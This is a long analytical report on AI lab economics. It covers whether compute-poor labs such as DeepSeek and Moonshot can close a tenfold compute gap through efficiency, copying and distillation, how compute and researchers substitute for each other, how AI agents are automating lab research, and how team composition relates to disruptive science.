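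The list of famous inventions is fairly weak evidence, because it doesn't show how much each lab discovered relative to its compute. There is a stronger reason to doubt that invention closes the gap: the labs with less compute publish so much. DeepSeek described both GRPO and latent attention in open papers, so any lab with ten times the compute could adopt them too.

### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

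People often cite DeepSeek's V3 model, from December 2024, as proof that a very good model can be cheap. In its technical report, DeepSeek calculated a cost of $5.576 million by assuming a rent of $2 an hour for 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 made for China.

The stated number of hours is believable. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which requires 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. To finish in that time, the chips had to run at about a third of their peak speed, which is normal for a large training run.

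But the $5.6 million covers a single successful training run. DeepSeek itself excluded earlier research and trial runs from that figure. It also leaves out salaries and the further training that turned V3 into DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that made the company famous.

*A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) cites experts who put the true compute cost closer to half a billion dollars. An estimate that high probably includes chips that DeepSeek bought and later used for other models. If DeepSeek put 10% to 23% of its research compute into final runs, as OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai did, the research compute behind V3 would have cost $25 million to $58 million at the same rent.

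V3 was still cheap by American standards. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $480 million on final training runs in 2024, although that covered several models. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking may have cost about as little as V3. Willison quotes a CNBC report that it cost $4.6 million to train, but the figure came from an unnamed source and CNBC could not verify it.

### DeepSeek's researchers

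If DeepSeek got more from each chip than its rivals, its people may be part of the reason. Zegart and Johnston traced the careers of 211 of the 223 people credited on the company's first five papers. Of the 201 whose affiliations they could find, 111 had studied and worked only at Chinese institutions. Another 49 had spent time at an American one, most for just a year.

Zegart and Johnston reject the popular story that DeepSeek succeeded with untested young researchers. They point to the 31 people who contributed to all five papers, who had a median of 501 citations, compared with 338 for the people credited on OpenAI's o1 report. The comparison isn't quite fair, because it sets DeepSeek's most regular contributors against OpenAI's whole list. The median for all of DeepSeek's authors was 249. Citations are also a poor measure of the engineering skill that large training runs need.

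A June 2026 update from the Hoover Institution added two more papers, counted 356 authors and again found 31 people who had worked on every paper. These are presumably the same 31 people, since anyone on all seven papers was also on the first five, unless the update's stricter rules for counting authors changed the original group. Some may no longer work at DeepSeek, which has sometimes credited people who had already left. Even so, the core is unusually stable for a field in which researchers change jobs so often.

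DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, described a flat organisation in a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, in which researchers chose their own problems, formed groups around promising ideas and could use the company's chips without asking for approval. He said latent attention began as one young researcher's personal interest, and that a team then spent months getting it to work. The company does have some ranks, though. Its paper on R1 lists 18 of 194 contributors as "core contributors".

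This suggests but doesn't prove that DeepSeek's structure caused its results. Liang was describing his own company while it was doing well, and nobody has compared it with a similar lab that had more managers. Meta's TBD Lab also had few layers of management but hasn't reached first place. DeepSeek had other advantages too. Liang's hedge fund, High-Flyer, paid for the lab and had bought about 10,000 Nvidia chips before the United States restricted their export.

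### Copying other labs' methods

Poor labs also benefit from spillovers, which occur when knowledge that one lab paid for reaches others. A lab can read papers, hire people from a rival or work out a method from hints. Sometimes it helps just to know that something is possible, because a lab can then commit people and chips to a problem without worrying that it has no solution.

Epoch AI gives an example from biology. In late 2020 Google DeepMind showed that AlphaFold 2 could predict the shapes of proteins, but revealed only an outline of the method. Within about seven months, a small academic team had built RoseTTAFold, which scored 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90%.

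DeepSeek-R1 is the best example from language models. It came out 130 days after OpenAI's o1 and performed about as well on some tests. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and guesses that o1 took about ten times as much. OpenAI had already shown that long reasoning could be worth the compute, so DeepSeek did not have to discover this itself.

But copying takes time. If the best methods become 3 to 10 times as efficient each year, and a lab needs three months to copy them and train a new model, the leader's methods will by then be 1.3 to 1.8 times as efficient as that lab's. That is a small disadvantage, but even a lab that copied instantly would only match the leader's methods, and it would still have a tenth of the compute.

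Copying can also lower research costs for a lab with less money, since others have already paid to find out what fails. The savings seem limited, though. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments and other research than on their final training runs, which suggests that they can't simply follow another lab's recipe.

Rich labs copy other labs' methods too. Epoch AI relays a rumour that Anthropic reproduced OpenAI's reasoning method within about two weeks of the announcement, far faster than DeepSeek did. Copying therefore helps explain why poor labs don't fall further behind, but not how they make up for having fewer chips.

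### Distillation

Distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, more plausibly favours poorer labs, because the leader has no stronger model to learn from.

In the original form of distillation, the student model learns the probability that the teacher gives to every possible next token. A rival that pays to use the teacher usually gets only the text, which contains less information. That can be enough, because the teacher's worked solutions show the student how to break up a problem and check each step.

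DeepSeek demonstrated this with its own models. It used R1 to help prepare about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens, and trained smaller Qwen models from Alibaba on them. Epoch AI gives the results:

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
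| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

AIME and MATH test competition mathematics, and GPQA tests graduate-level science. One pass through the examples takes about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP for the 32B model, or a five-thousandth of the compute that went into R1. With that much compute, the model got most of R1's score on all three tests.

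The experiment shows that a lab can use little compute to add reasoning to a model that already knows a lot. Alibaba had already trained Qwen2.5 on up to 18 trillion tokens, which for the 32B model comes to about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly as much as R1 itself. The distilled model depends on that earlier training, so distillation doesn't cut the total compute needed to make a model by a factor of 5,000.

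The results also don't show how well the students do on other work. The smallest lost 13 points on MATH but 38 on GPQA, where guessing earns 25%. Mathematics scores may have held up so well partly because DeepSeek made the two smallest students from versions of Qwen that Alibaba had specialised for mathematics. Every student scored below its teacher on every test, so the table is no evidence that a lab can overtake its rivals this way.

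The evidence on how much distillation helps with broader abilities is patchy. Epoch AI cites Olmo 3, an open model that beat others of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens, though distillation was only one part of its recipe. In another case, human voters preferred OpenAI's full GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time, but small models like GPT-5 mini tend to be worse at recalling facts. Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a poorer lab come close to the frontier with several times less compute, but not ten times less.

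The data is cheap as well. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting at least 10 million exchanges with Claude, which might amount to 100 billion tokens. Anthropic charges $15 per million tokens of output from its mid-range Sonnet models, so the data would cost $1.5 million, less than 1% of what MiniMax spends on research compute in a year.

The leaders can respond by keeping their best models to themselves or selling them only to selected customers. A student model also needs its own reinforcement learning, because it becomes reliable at long tasks by practising and learning from its own mistakes. That takes compute and a large stock of practice tasks, which a rich lab can buy more easily.

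### The dispute over American models

In September 2026 three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), accepts that distillation is a legitimate research technique but objects to how these companies got the data. The agencies describe bulk subscriptions that teams of developers shared, and a grey market of proxy services that let the companies get around geographic restrictions and hide who was sending the queries. They also assert that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy.

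A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, November 2026). Reuters also reported that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' outputs to build competing models.

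The agencies describe "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges". DeepSeek's own experiment needed only about 4 billion tokens, so that much data could make a real difference to how a model reasons. It is still tiny compared with the 14.8 trillion tokens that V3 was trained on. But a small amount of very good data may matter more than a large amount of ordinary text, so the amount of data doesn't show whether distillation is the core of these companies' work.

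The Chinese models' performance is more informative, and it favours the view that distillation is one factor among several. Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on private office tasks, and Kimi K3.1 Pro beat every American model on the terminal test. A model that only imitates others shouldn't be better than all of them, although it could combine the strengths of several. Moonshot must have added something of its own, probably through reinforcement learning, but it might not have come as far without the American data.

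### Can efficiency offset a tenfold gap?

Epoch AI concludes that labs with less compute "probably can't fully make up for their 10x compute disadvantage". Of the three routes, it expects only distillation to help them much more than it helps labs with more compute, but not enough to fully close the gap.

The lags Raschka measured fit this conclusion quite well. If effective compute at the frontier grows tenfold a year, a lab that is 64 to 130 days behind has a disadvantage in effective compute of about 1.5 to 2.3 times. At thirtyfold a year, the disadvantage would be 1.8 to 3.4 times. Either way, the poor labs seem to have made up most, but not all, of a tenfold gap.

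The strongest evidence against Epoch AI's view is that Moonshot has at times been ahead of labs with far more compute. In July it beat Google, Meta and SpaceXAI on the Intelligence Index. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Moonshot passed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in October. Programmers and companies can also use these models for real work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argued in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody had done anything economically valuable with DeepSeek-R1, but that Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could handle many of the tasks that had made Anthropic's fortune.

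The October result now looks weaker, because Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 11 points below GPT-6 Astra on version 5 of the index. Moonshot may have tuned its model to the older tests, fewer of which were private. Or the new tests may put more weight on science and general knowledge, where labs with less compute have the most trouble keeping up.

Moonshot may also have a tenth of OpenAI's total compute but be less far behind in the training run that produces its model. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses 104 billion parameters for each token, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). If it was trained on 30 trillion tokens, a guess based on what other large models have used, its training took about 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is nearly as much as Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, though OpenAI has since trained larger models.

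EconoTimes also reports that US limits on advanced computing could delay Z.ai's next large model, which had been expected in November, until 2027. These limits may provide a better test of how much compute matters. If the Chinese labs fall further behind while they keep the same researchers and can still distill American models, the lack of chips will be the most likely reason.

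## Is AI research held back more by compute or by people?

US limits on chips will hurt Chinese labs badly if every new idea takes a lot of compute to test, but less if good researchers can get by with fewer and smaller experiments. Economists would ask whether compute and people are substitutes or complements. If they are substitutes, a rich lab can make up for a mediocre team by buying more chips. If they are complements, the extra chips do little for that lab because it runs short of good ideas to test on them. Meta already had one of the world's largest stocks of AI chips when it started offering researchers nine-figure pay packages, which makes more sense if compute and people are complements.

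### Where research compute goes

The small share of research compute that goes to final training runs is similar at labs with very different budgets:

| Lab | Period | Research and development compute | Share spent on final training runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024–September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024–June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

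Epoch AI based its OpenAI total on press reports of documents shown to investors, which listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research. OpenAI was spreading the research cost over several years, so Epoch AI assumed two years and doubled the $1 billion. The total is rough because outsiders don't know how OpenAI separates "training" from "research". But even if it were only $3.5 billion, final training runs would account for about 14%.

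MiniMax's higher share comes largely from one video generator, Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu estimate that it cost about $18 million to train, with a range of $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, though this is somewhat too low because the total still includes Hailuo's experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites similar ratios for the open Olmo 3 models.

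These budgets don't show whether better researchers could have managed with fewer experiments. To find out, we would need to know how a lab's research output changes when either compute or research staff increases and the other stays the same.

### The production function

Economists often describe the relationship with this formula:

$$Y=\left[aK^{r}+(1-a)L^{r}\right]^{1/r}$$

*Y* is research output, *K* is compute, *L* is research labour, and *a*, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to compute. The number *r* sets how easily one input replaces the other, and economists usually convert it into the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − *r*). Compute and people are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. At 0, research needs them in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes.

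Suppose *a* is 0.5 and a lab starts with one unit of each input and produces one unit of output. The lab then gets ten times the compute and hires nobody.

At an elasticity of 2, *r* is 0.5. The square root of 10 is 3.16. Half of that is 1.58, so the bracket contains 1.58 + 0.5 = 2.08, and squaring it gives an output of 4.3. At an elasticity of 0.5, *r* is −1. The bracket contains 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55, and the output is 1/0.55, or 1.8. More compute shrinks the 0.05 towards zero, so output can never reach 2.

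| Elasticity | 10 times the compute | 100 times the compute | 10 times the compute, half the labour | A tenth of the compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 3.7 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 2.2 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 0.95 | 0.18 |

The fourth column is the most relevant to the race between labs. If the elasticity is 2, a lab with ten times its rival's compute and a team half as effective does nearly four times as much research as its rival. If the elasticity is 0.5, the same lab does slightly less than its rival.

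The last column describes a compute-poor lab. Such a lab also does badly if compute and researchers are complements, because its researchers spend their time waiting for chips. The Chinese labs' success in staying close to the leaders is weak evidence for a high elasticity of substitution. They also copy and distil from other labs, so their models are a poor measure of how much research they do themselves.

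### Two estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from what labs buy. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If a lab keeps its costs as low as it can, the production function implies that

$$\ln\frac{K}{L}=\sigma\ln\frac{w}{p}+\text{constant}$$

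where *σ* is the elasticity, *w* is the average pay and *p* is the price of a FLOP. When compute gets cheaper relative to people, every lab should buy more of it per employee. The more easily compute replaces people, the bigger the shift.

This equation gives an estimate of 2.58. A doubling of pay relative to the price of compute went with about six times as much compute per employee, so compute and employees look like strong substitutes.

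Whitfill and Wu then replaced raw compute as an input with the number of frontier-scale experiments a lab can run, which is its research compute divided by the compute of its training runs. They did this because researchers may need to test an idea at close to the size of the next big model to know whether it will work there, and those tests take more compute as models grow. The estimated elasticity is then −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would make experiments and people perfect complements.

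A made-up case shows how the same purchases can support both answers. Over some years, compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to pay, the frontier training run becomes 100 times larger, and a lab buys 100 times as much research compute per researcher. If we measure raw compute, the elasticity is 2, because the lab bought 100 times as much per researcher when the relative price fell tenfold. But a frontier-scale experiment now costs ten times as much relative to pay, and the lab still runs the same number per researcher. It did not replace the more expensive experiments with people, so by this measure the elasticity is 0.

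The right answer therefore depends on whether useful experiments have to grow with the frontier, which the regressions can't determine. The frontier-experiments estimate also relies on an assumption about research compute, which labs don't publish. Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always one third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This fixes the number of frontier experiments at the same value for every lab in every year. The estimate could be badly wrong if the fraction changed over the decade, as they acknowledge. If the fraction was constant but not one third, the constant in the equation would absorb the error. The regression accounts for 98% of the variation, but this doesn't make the estimate more trustworthy, because training compute is on both sides of the equation.

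The rest of the data is also thin. Headcounts include sales and office staff, and much of the pay data comes from job advertisements and salary websites. Four labs are too few for reliable standard errors. Pay, chip prices and model size all moved steadily in the same direction, so the effect of prices is hard to separate from that of increased investment. The raw-compute estimate falls to 1.49 when only the years since 2020 are used, and to 0.89 when compute prices are calculated differently. The second figure is on the complements side of 1, although Whitfill and Wu describe their results as qualitatively similar throughout. The frontier-experiments estimate stays between −0.77 and 0.13 in all of their checks.

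### How much compute past ideas needed

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) checks more directly whether useful experiments have to be large. Barnett listed 36 pre-training improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, found the paper that introduced each one, and added up the compute used in that paper's experiments.

Many of the 36 improvements needed little compute. The experiments in the paper that introduced the Transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which one H100 at 35% of its peak speed could do in about 32 hours. Nine of the 36 took almost no computation, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and needed no full training run to confirm. Some of those nine still required a lot of hardware for a short time. ZeRO, a method for splitting a model across many chips, needed about as much computing speed as 50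 H100s provide. Someone limited to eight H100s, or to the compute that OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, could have made about half of the improvements.

For the improvements that did take significant compute, the amount used grew about 2.5-fold a year, with a 95% range of 1.9 to 3.4. Training compute at the frontier has grown 4- to 5-fold a year. Over five years, 2.5-fold annual growth makes experiments about 100 times larger, while 4.5-fold growth makes training runs more than 1,800 times larger. If both trends are right, experiments do have to grow, but much more slowly than the models they are for. The truth would then be somewhere between Whitfill and Wu's two versions.

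These figures cover only the successes, though. A lab that tries 50 ideas to find a good one uses compute on all 50, and Barnett calls the totals a lower bound on the compute that researchers used. Papers that introduce an idea often leave it to others to test it at scale, and the count treats the Transformer as equal to a minor adjustment. It also omits post-training and everything the closed labs haven't published. Inventing something can take little compute even when finding out whether it belongs in a $500 million training run takes a lot, which would explain how labs can spend billions on experiments while many famous ideas took very little compute.

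### Newer evidence

No later study has produced a firm estimate of the elasticity. Whitfill and Wu both co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which calls their earlier findings inconclusive. It proposes that labs give randomly chosen teams extra people or extra compute. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

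*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes that different research tasks are complements, with an elasticity between 0 and 1. But its model covers only how AI labour replaces human labour. The paper notes that experiment compute could hold back progress, but leaves it out of the model.

The labs' budgets give a rough indication of which input matters more at the margin. In the standard theory, if a lab spends its money well, each input's share of the budget equals the percentage gain in output from 1% more of that input. In 2025, research compute made up about 58% of combined spending on research compute and staff at Anthropic, 75% at MiniMax and 72% at Z.ai. On these figures, 10% more research compute would raise Anthropic's research output by about 6%, and 10% more staff by about 4%. Anthropic's staff figure includes all its other costs, so the real gap is probably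 wider. And if a lab can't get all the chips it wants at the going price, an extra chip is worth more to it than its budget indicates.

So for a typical frontier lab, a little more compute probably helps more than a few more average employees. This comparison doesn't cover exceptional employees, because *L* counts every hour of labour equally. A researcher who picks better experiments makes all of the lab's compute more productive.

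### Buying research labour with compute

All of this treats compute and people as separate purchases. A lab can now also turn compute into research labour by running AI agents. Whitfill and Wu express this as

$$L = H+\frac{A\,K_{\text{inf}}}{c}$$

*H* is the number of human researchers, *K*_inf is the inference compute the lab gives to agents, and *c* is the compute needed to run one agent that can do a researcher's whole job. *A* rises as better algorithms let agents run on less compute.

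If AI agents could do everything researchers do, money would nearly decide which lab leads. A lab with ten times the chips could run ten times as many experiments and ten times as many agents as researchers, and the production function gives ten times the output whatever the elasticity is. A good team at a small lab would lose most of its value.

Agents can't do that yet, but labs already use a lot of them. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents in its research organisation were working 3.1 workdays for every human workday by mid-August, whereas before June they had worked fewer hours than people. The median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at the prices customers pay. Over 250 working days, that comes to $150,000, slightly less than half of a junior researcher's pay. The top tenth used more than $7,000 a day. In July, OpenAI said that the share of its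 research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

If an agent-workday were worth as much as a human one, which is a generous assumption, a lab with ten times the compute and the same staff could have 31 agents per researcher instead of 3.1. Its total labour would be 7.8 times as large. At an elasticity of 0.5, the extra compute would raise its output almost ninefold, instead of the 1.8-fold in the earlier example. The real effect is smaller because agents still need people. Over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention.

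In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of research automation. By this measure, Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude does most of a task from high-level instructions while a person supervises. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents. Claude then studied how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated it on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude at least collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it with full autonomy.

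The rise since February is probably too large to come from rating errors, but the 26% is less certain because Anthropic's own models did the rating. It also measures the share of work that Claude leads, and those tasks may not determine how good the next model is.

Agents can already do some research very well. In an Anthropic experiment described by gentic.news, Claude agents closed 97% of the gap on a safety research problem for about $18,000. Two human researchers closed 23% of it in a week. Their time would cost about $13,000 at a junior researcher's salary, so the agents did far better for a similar amount of money. But people had chosen the problem, and it came with a score the agents could use to check whether they were improving.

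Much larger teams are possible. OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations used about 10,000 agents. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that a single developer could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers. They start from OpenAI's ability to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. In one set of research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in the length of a human workday, and dividing 10¹³ by 500,000 gives 20 million researchers. The estimate could be ten times too high or too low. It also assumes that agents as good as top researchers would cost no more to run than today's, and that the lab would give them all of its inference compute, leaving none for customers.

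### How much faster research has become

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026), reporting on a securities filing, puts the third-quarter figure per engineer at over 45 times the 2024 level.

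Nobody thinks research is going 45 times as fast. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, which tests AI models, applied several standard economic models to the eightfold figure and concluded that coding agents alone must have at least doubled a researcher's effective output. That assumes the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. In a March poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median answer was that Claude Mythos Preview had roughly quadrupled their output. But Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, though it didn't believe the work was going twice as fast.

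These claims can all be roughly true, because work that nobody has automated limits the overall speed. If agents had instantly finished the 26% of work that Claude led, and nothing else had changed, the total would have taken 74% as long, a speed-up of only 1.35 times.

The production function also helps explain a dispute about how much faster researchers would speed up AI progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take about a 40-fold productivity gain, roughly ten times the fourfold gain its staff reported. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that about fivefold would be enough. With *a* at 0.5 and compute held constant, Anthropic's figure corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.5, and Redwood Research's to about 0.7. Both are below 1, meaning that compute and researchers are complements, so even Redwood Research's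 more optimistic figure implies that a shortage of compute would cancel much of the benefit of faster researchers. These elasticities are only rough, because AI progress depends on more than research output.

### Experiments and judgement

Agents use chips that could have run experiments. If useful experiments have to get bigger as frontier models do, a lab that keeps adding agents will end up with more ideas than it can test. OpenAI calls compute "another gating factor" and expects it to matter more as other obstacles shrink. Experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, but the company's compute had grown too, so the record doesn't show that agents were responsible.

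A restriction OpenAI imposed on its own researchers suggests that chips are scarce there. On 7 August, it limited work on its new Astra model to more secure systems. The compute used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59% in the following week, and researchers working on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. They evidently had plenty of other work waiting for chips, though that work may not have included their best ideas.

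Chan and colleagues say the evidence is mixed on whether compute is a bottleneck. Small experiments may reveal little about very large models, but scaling laws already let researchers extrapolate from small runs, and better research could improve those extrapolations. If agents found ways to learn more from small experiments, they would replace compute with labour. Some delays would remain even then, because training runs can take three months or more and agents working in parallel may duplicate one another's work.

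Choosing what to work on is still mostly a human job. At OpenAI, high-level planning accounts for a minimal fraction of what agents write, and people set priorities and decide which results to pursue. But Claude's judgement has improved. Anthropic compared its models' choices with its researchers' at difficult points in real projects, and the models' score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Picking the next step is easier than picking the project, since somebody has already decided what the project is for, but the result is still evidence against assuming that only people will ever supply judgement.

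For AI progress to accelerate without more compute or staff, each extra point that models score on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make research at least 15% more productive, according to a rough calculation in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in early 2025. Even if staff had become four times as productive in that time, the gain would be only 9% per point. To reach 15%, they would have had to become nine times as productive. Below that threshold, a lab's progress would gradually slow on a fixed budget, so labs still have to keep raising money. However, the gain per point seems to be increasing.

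Agents may also give an advantage to whichever lab already has the best model. If two labs have the same number of chips, the one with better agents gets more research labour from them. A lab that is behind can pay to use a rival's agents, as xAI's staff did when they wrote code with Claude, but it can only use the models that the rival is willing to sell.

Anthropic has described three possible futures for AI development. Progress could stall, which Anthropic considers least likely. AI could take over its own development entirely, and compute alone would then set the pace, as The Decoder reports. Or people could keep setting the direction while a firm of 100 does the work of 10,000 or more. Such a firm would need a lot of compute, and its results would depend heavily on who the 100 people were.

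## Do new people and new leaders bring new ideas?

If 100 people are going to direct thousands of agents, a lab has to decide whether to bring in newcomers or keep a group that already works well together. Meta put many of its recruits from rival companies into TBD Lab, while 31 people worked on all of DeepSeek's first five papers. Frontier labs publish little about how their teams work, so most of the evidence on which approach leads to better ideas comes from the author lists of scientific papers.

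### Experienced people in new combinations

Guimerà, Uzzi and colleagues (2005), in *Team Assembly Mechanisms Determine Collaboration Network Structure and Team Performance*, modelled how creative teams form. They compared the model with 2,258 Broadway musicals and almost 89,000 papers in social psychology, economics, ecology and astronomy. It has three parameters:

- *m* is the number of people in the team.
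- *p* is the chance that a member is an incumbent, meaning someone who has worked in the field before. Everyone else is a newcomer.
- *q* is the chance that an incumbent who joins other incumbents comes from among their past collaborators. Otherwise the model picks an incumbent at random from the whole field.

In social psychology, *p* was 0.56 and *q* was 0.78. Both members of a two-person team would therefore be incumbents 31% of the time (0.56 squared), and they would be repeating an old partnership 24% of the time (0.31 × 0.78). In the real data, 22% of the links within teams were repeats.

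The researchers then estimated *p* and *q* for each journal and compared them with its impact factor, which is roughly the number of citations its recent papers receive on average. In three of the four sciences, journals with more impact had more incumbents, and those incumbents were less inclined to choose past collaborators. The top and bottom journals in two of the fields show how large the differences were:

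| Journal | Impact factor | *p* | *q* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Journal of Personality and Social Psychology | 3.9 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| Social Behavior and Personality | 0.2 | 0.26 | above 1 |
| Quarterly Journal of Economics | 4.8 | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| Applied Economics | 0.2 | 0.26 | above 1 |

A probability can't exceed 1, so the entry means that incumbents in those journals went back to old partners even more often than the model can reproduce. Repeats still made up a larger share of all links at the top social psychology journal (20%) than at the bottom one (8%), because it takes two incumbents to repeat a partnership.

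Team size was less closely related to impact. In social psychology, teams grew faster at the high-impact journals. Broadway teams grew from two people to seven while the musical was still developing as a form, then stayed at about seven for 55 years. In astronomy, neither *p* nor *q* was clearly related to impact, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

These results favour experienced people who have not all worked together before, which is roughly what a lab gets by hiring from several rivals. But the comparison covers only six to ten journals in each field, and good journals may prefer established authors. People also counted as incumbents only if they had published in the same journal before, so some of the "newcomers" were probably well-known scientists.

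Liu, Jaiswal and colleagues (2022), in *Team formation and team performance*, scored individual papers instead of journals. They defined a team's freshness as the share of its pairs of authors who had not published together in the previous 20 years. A team of five has ten pairs, so if four of them are new, its freshness is 0.4. For 12.8 million papers, they related freshness, *f*, to the citations a paper received in ten years, *C*:

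$$\ln(C+1)=0.212f-0.358f^2+\text{other factors}$$

The other factors include team size, field, year and the number of countries involved. Citations peak where *f* is 0.212/(2 × 0.358), or about 0.30. The paper recommends that teams aim for this level and notes that the average team was already above it by 2018, at 0.44.

Even at the peak of 30% new pairs, however, the formula gives a team only about 3% more citations than one made up entirely of old partners. A team of complete strangers gets about 14% fewer than the old partners. The best share of new pairs also varies by field, from 9% in mathematics to 46% in history, so the 30% figure isn't much use to a manager.

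In teams of ten or more, however, citations rose steadily with freshness. Liu and colleagues suggest that a few unfamiliar pairs can disrupt a small team but hardly affect a large one. TBD Lab, with about 50 people, would count as large.

### The disruption index

Citations are a poor measure of new ideas, because a paper that improves a popular method can get as many as one that replaces it. To tell these apart, many researchers use the disruption index, which Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith introduced in 2017. It depends on whether later authors still cite the work that a paper built on:

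$$D=\frac{N_F-N_B}{N_F+N_B+N_R}$$

- *N*_F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references.
- *N*_B is the number that cite the paper and at least one of its references.
- *N*_R is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper.

The index *D* runs from −1, when all later papers cite a paper together with its references, to 1, when they all cite the paper without its references. Suppose ten later papers cite a paper, six without its references and four with them, and another ten cite only the references. Then *D* is (6 − 4)/20, or 0.1, so the paper is slightly disruptive.

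In *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (2017; a version appeared in *Nature* in 2019), Wu, Wang and Evans calculated the disruption index for tens of millions of papers, and for patents and software projects. In all three, disruption fell as teams grew. Single authors were as likely as teams of five to write a paper in the most-cited 5%, but 72% more likely to write one in the most disruptive 5%. Small teams also drew on older and less popular work, and their papers took longer to attract attention.

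Some of this difference exists because large and small teams do different kinds of research. But about two thirds of it remained when the researchers allowed for subject and compared papers that the same scientist wrote in teams of different sizes. The pattern held in 90% of disciplines. The consistent exceptions were fields such as engineering and computing, where people publish mainly at conferences, because the data left out conference papers. AI is one of those fields, so the study is weaker evidence about AI than its size suggests.

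Wu and colleagues also found that, among papers from 2008 to 2012 that acknowledged funding from large government agencies, those by small teams were no more disruptive than those by large ones. They suggest that reviewers may prefer safe proposals, or that a team with a grant may feel bound to its original plan. If they are right, a rich lab doesn't get new ideas just by paying for small teams, and Zuckerberg's decision not to set deadlines for TBD Lab may have mattered as much as the lab's size.

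### The dispute over team size

One flaw in the index is that a longer reference list can change a paper's score even if nothing else in the paper changes. Suppose the paper in the example above had listed 20 more references. Two of the six papers that seemed to cite it but none of its sources might turn out to cite one of the extra references, and another 20 papers might cite only the extra references. *D* would then be (4 − 6)/40, or −0.05, and the same findings would count as slightly developmental.

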